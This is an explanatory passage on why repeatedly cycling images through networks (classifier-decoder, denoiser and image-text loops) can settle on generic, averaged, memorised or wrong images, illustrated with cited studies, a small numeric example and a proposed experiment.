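Convergence alone doesn't show that a network has learned anything. Berlyand, Sarapin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Randomly initialized autoencoders* that an untrained network with random weights can send every input to zero if it has enough layers, small enough weights and no constant terms. The appearance of the endpoint is therefore more informative than convergence itself.

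### Why the loop can end on a generic or wrong image

Averaging can produce a generic image. *From Modes to Memories* (López Amado, Fumero and Locatello, 2026) studies denoisers, networks that estimate a clean image from a noisy one. An ideal denoiser outputs an average of its training images, giving more weight to those closest to its input. The assumed noise level determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

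Suppose the training set contains only the numbers 0 and 10, and the loop starts at 3. With a noise level of 2, the first pass gives 0.07 and the loop settles at almost exactly 0. With a noise level of 10, the first two passes give 4.5 and 4.9, and the loop approaches 5, the average of the training set but not a member of it. An average of photographs would be blurry. A decoder trained on pixel error also outputs averages, which may be why Dosovitskiy and Brox's version diverged so quickly.

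Images duplicated in the training data can also attract the loop. López Amado and colleagues trained a denoiser on CIFAR-10 with some images duplicated. Images that appeared at least eight times stayed in place at noise levels roughly seven to ten times as high as for images that appeared once. An endpoint may therefore reflect what was common in the training data more than what was in the original image.

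Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, observed a drift towards generic images in a loop that alternated between images and text. One model generated an image from a description, another described the image, and the first generated a new image from that description. After 100 passes, 700 runs had ended in about 12 groups of similar scenes, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room.

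The change from one description to the next levelled off after about 20 passes, by which time the descriptions had moved far from their starting points. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in the size of these changes, and the choice of image generator explained 0.2%. This comparison favours the describing model because the changes are in the text it writes. Even so, the endpoint depends on both halves of the loop, so when the loop uses a classifier, the endpoint can't be attributed to the decoder alone.

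Some loops never settle on one image. Sharma and Martiniani (2026) found in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* that repeatedly adding and removing noise could produce nearly monochrome pictures or patterns that kept oscillating. In a classifier's loop, an oscillating picture could alternate between two classes.

Repeating the loop can also strengthen an error. Suppose that, for a photograph of a lynx, the classifier's logit for tabby cat is 0.8 higher than its logit for lynx, and the decoder draws a slightly more typical tabby than the logits indicate. The margin might grow to 1.5 on the next pass and 3 on the one after. The wrong class becomes more stable and the classifier's confidence in it rises with each pass, although the loop receives no new information about the photograph. If the decoder instead restored some of the lynx's features, the loop could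 move to the correct class and be just as stable there.

Running the 2021 models for 20 passes with fixed random numbers, and splitting the results by whether the original classification was correct, would show which of these happens more often. Some runs should start from noise. If they end at the same tabby as the run that started from the lynx photograph, that tabby is a default of the two networks, and we can infer little about the photograph from it.
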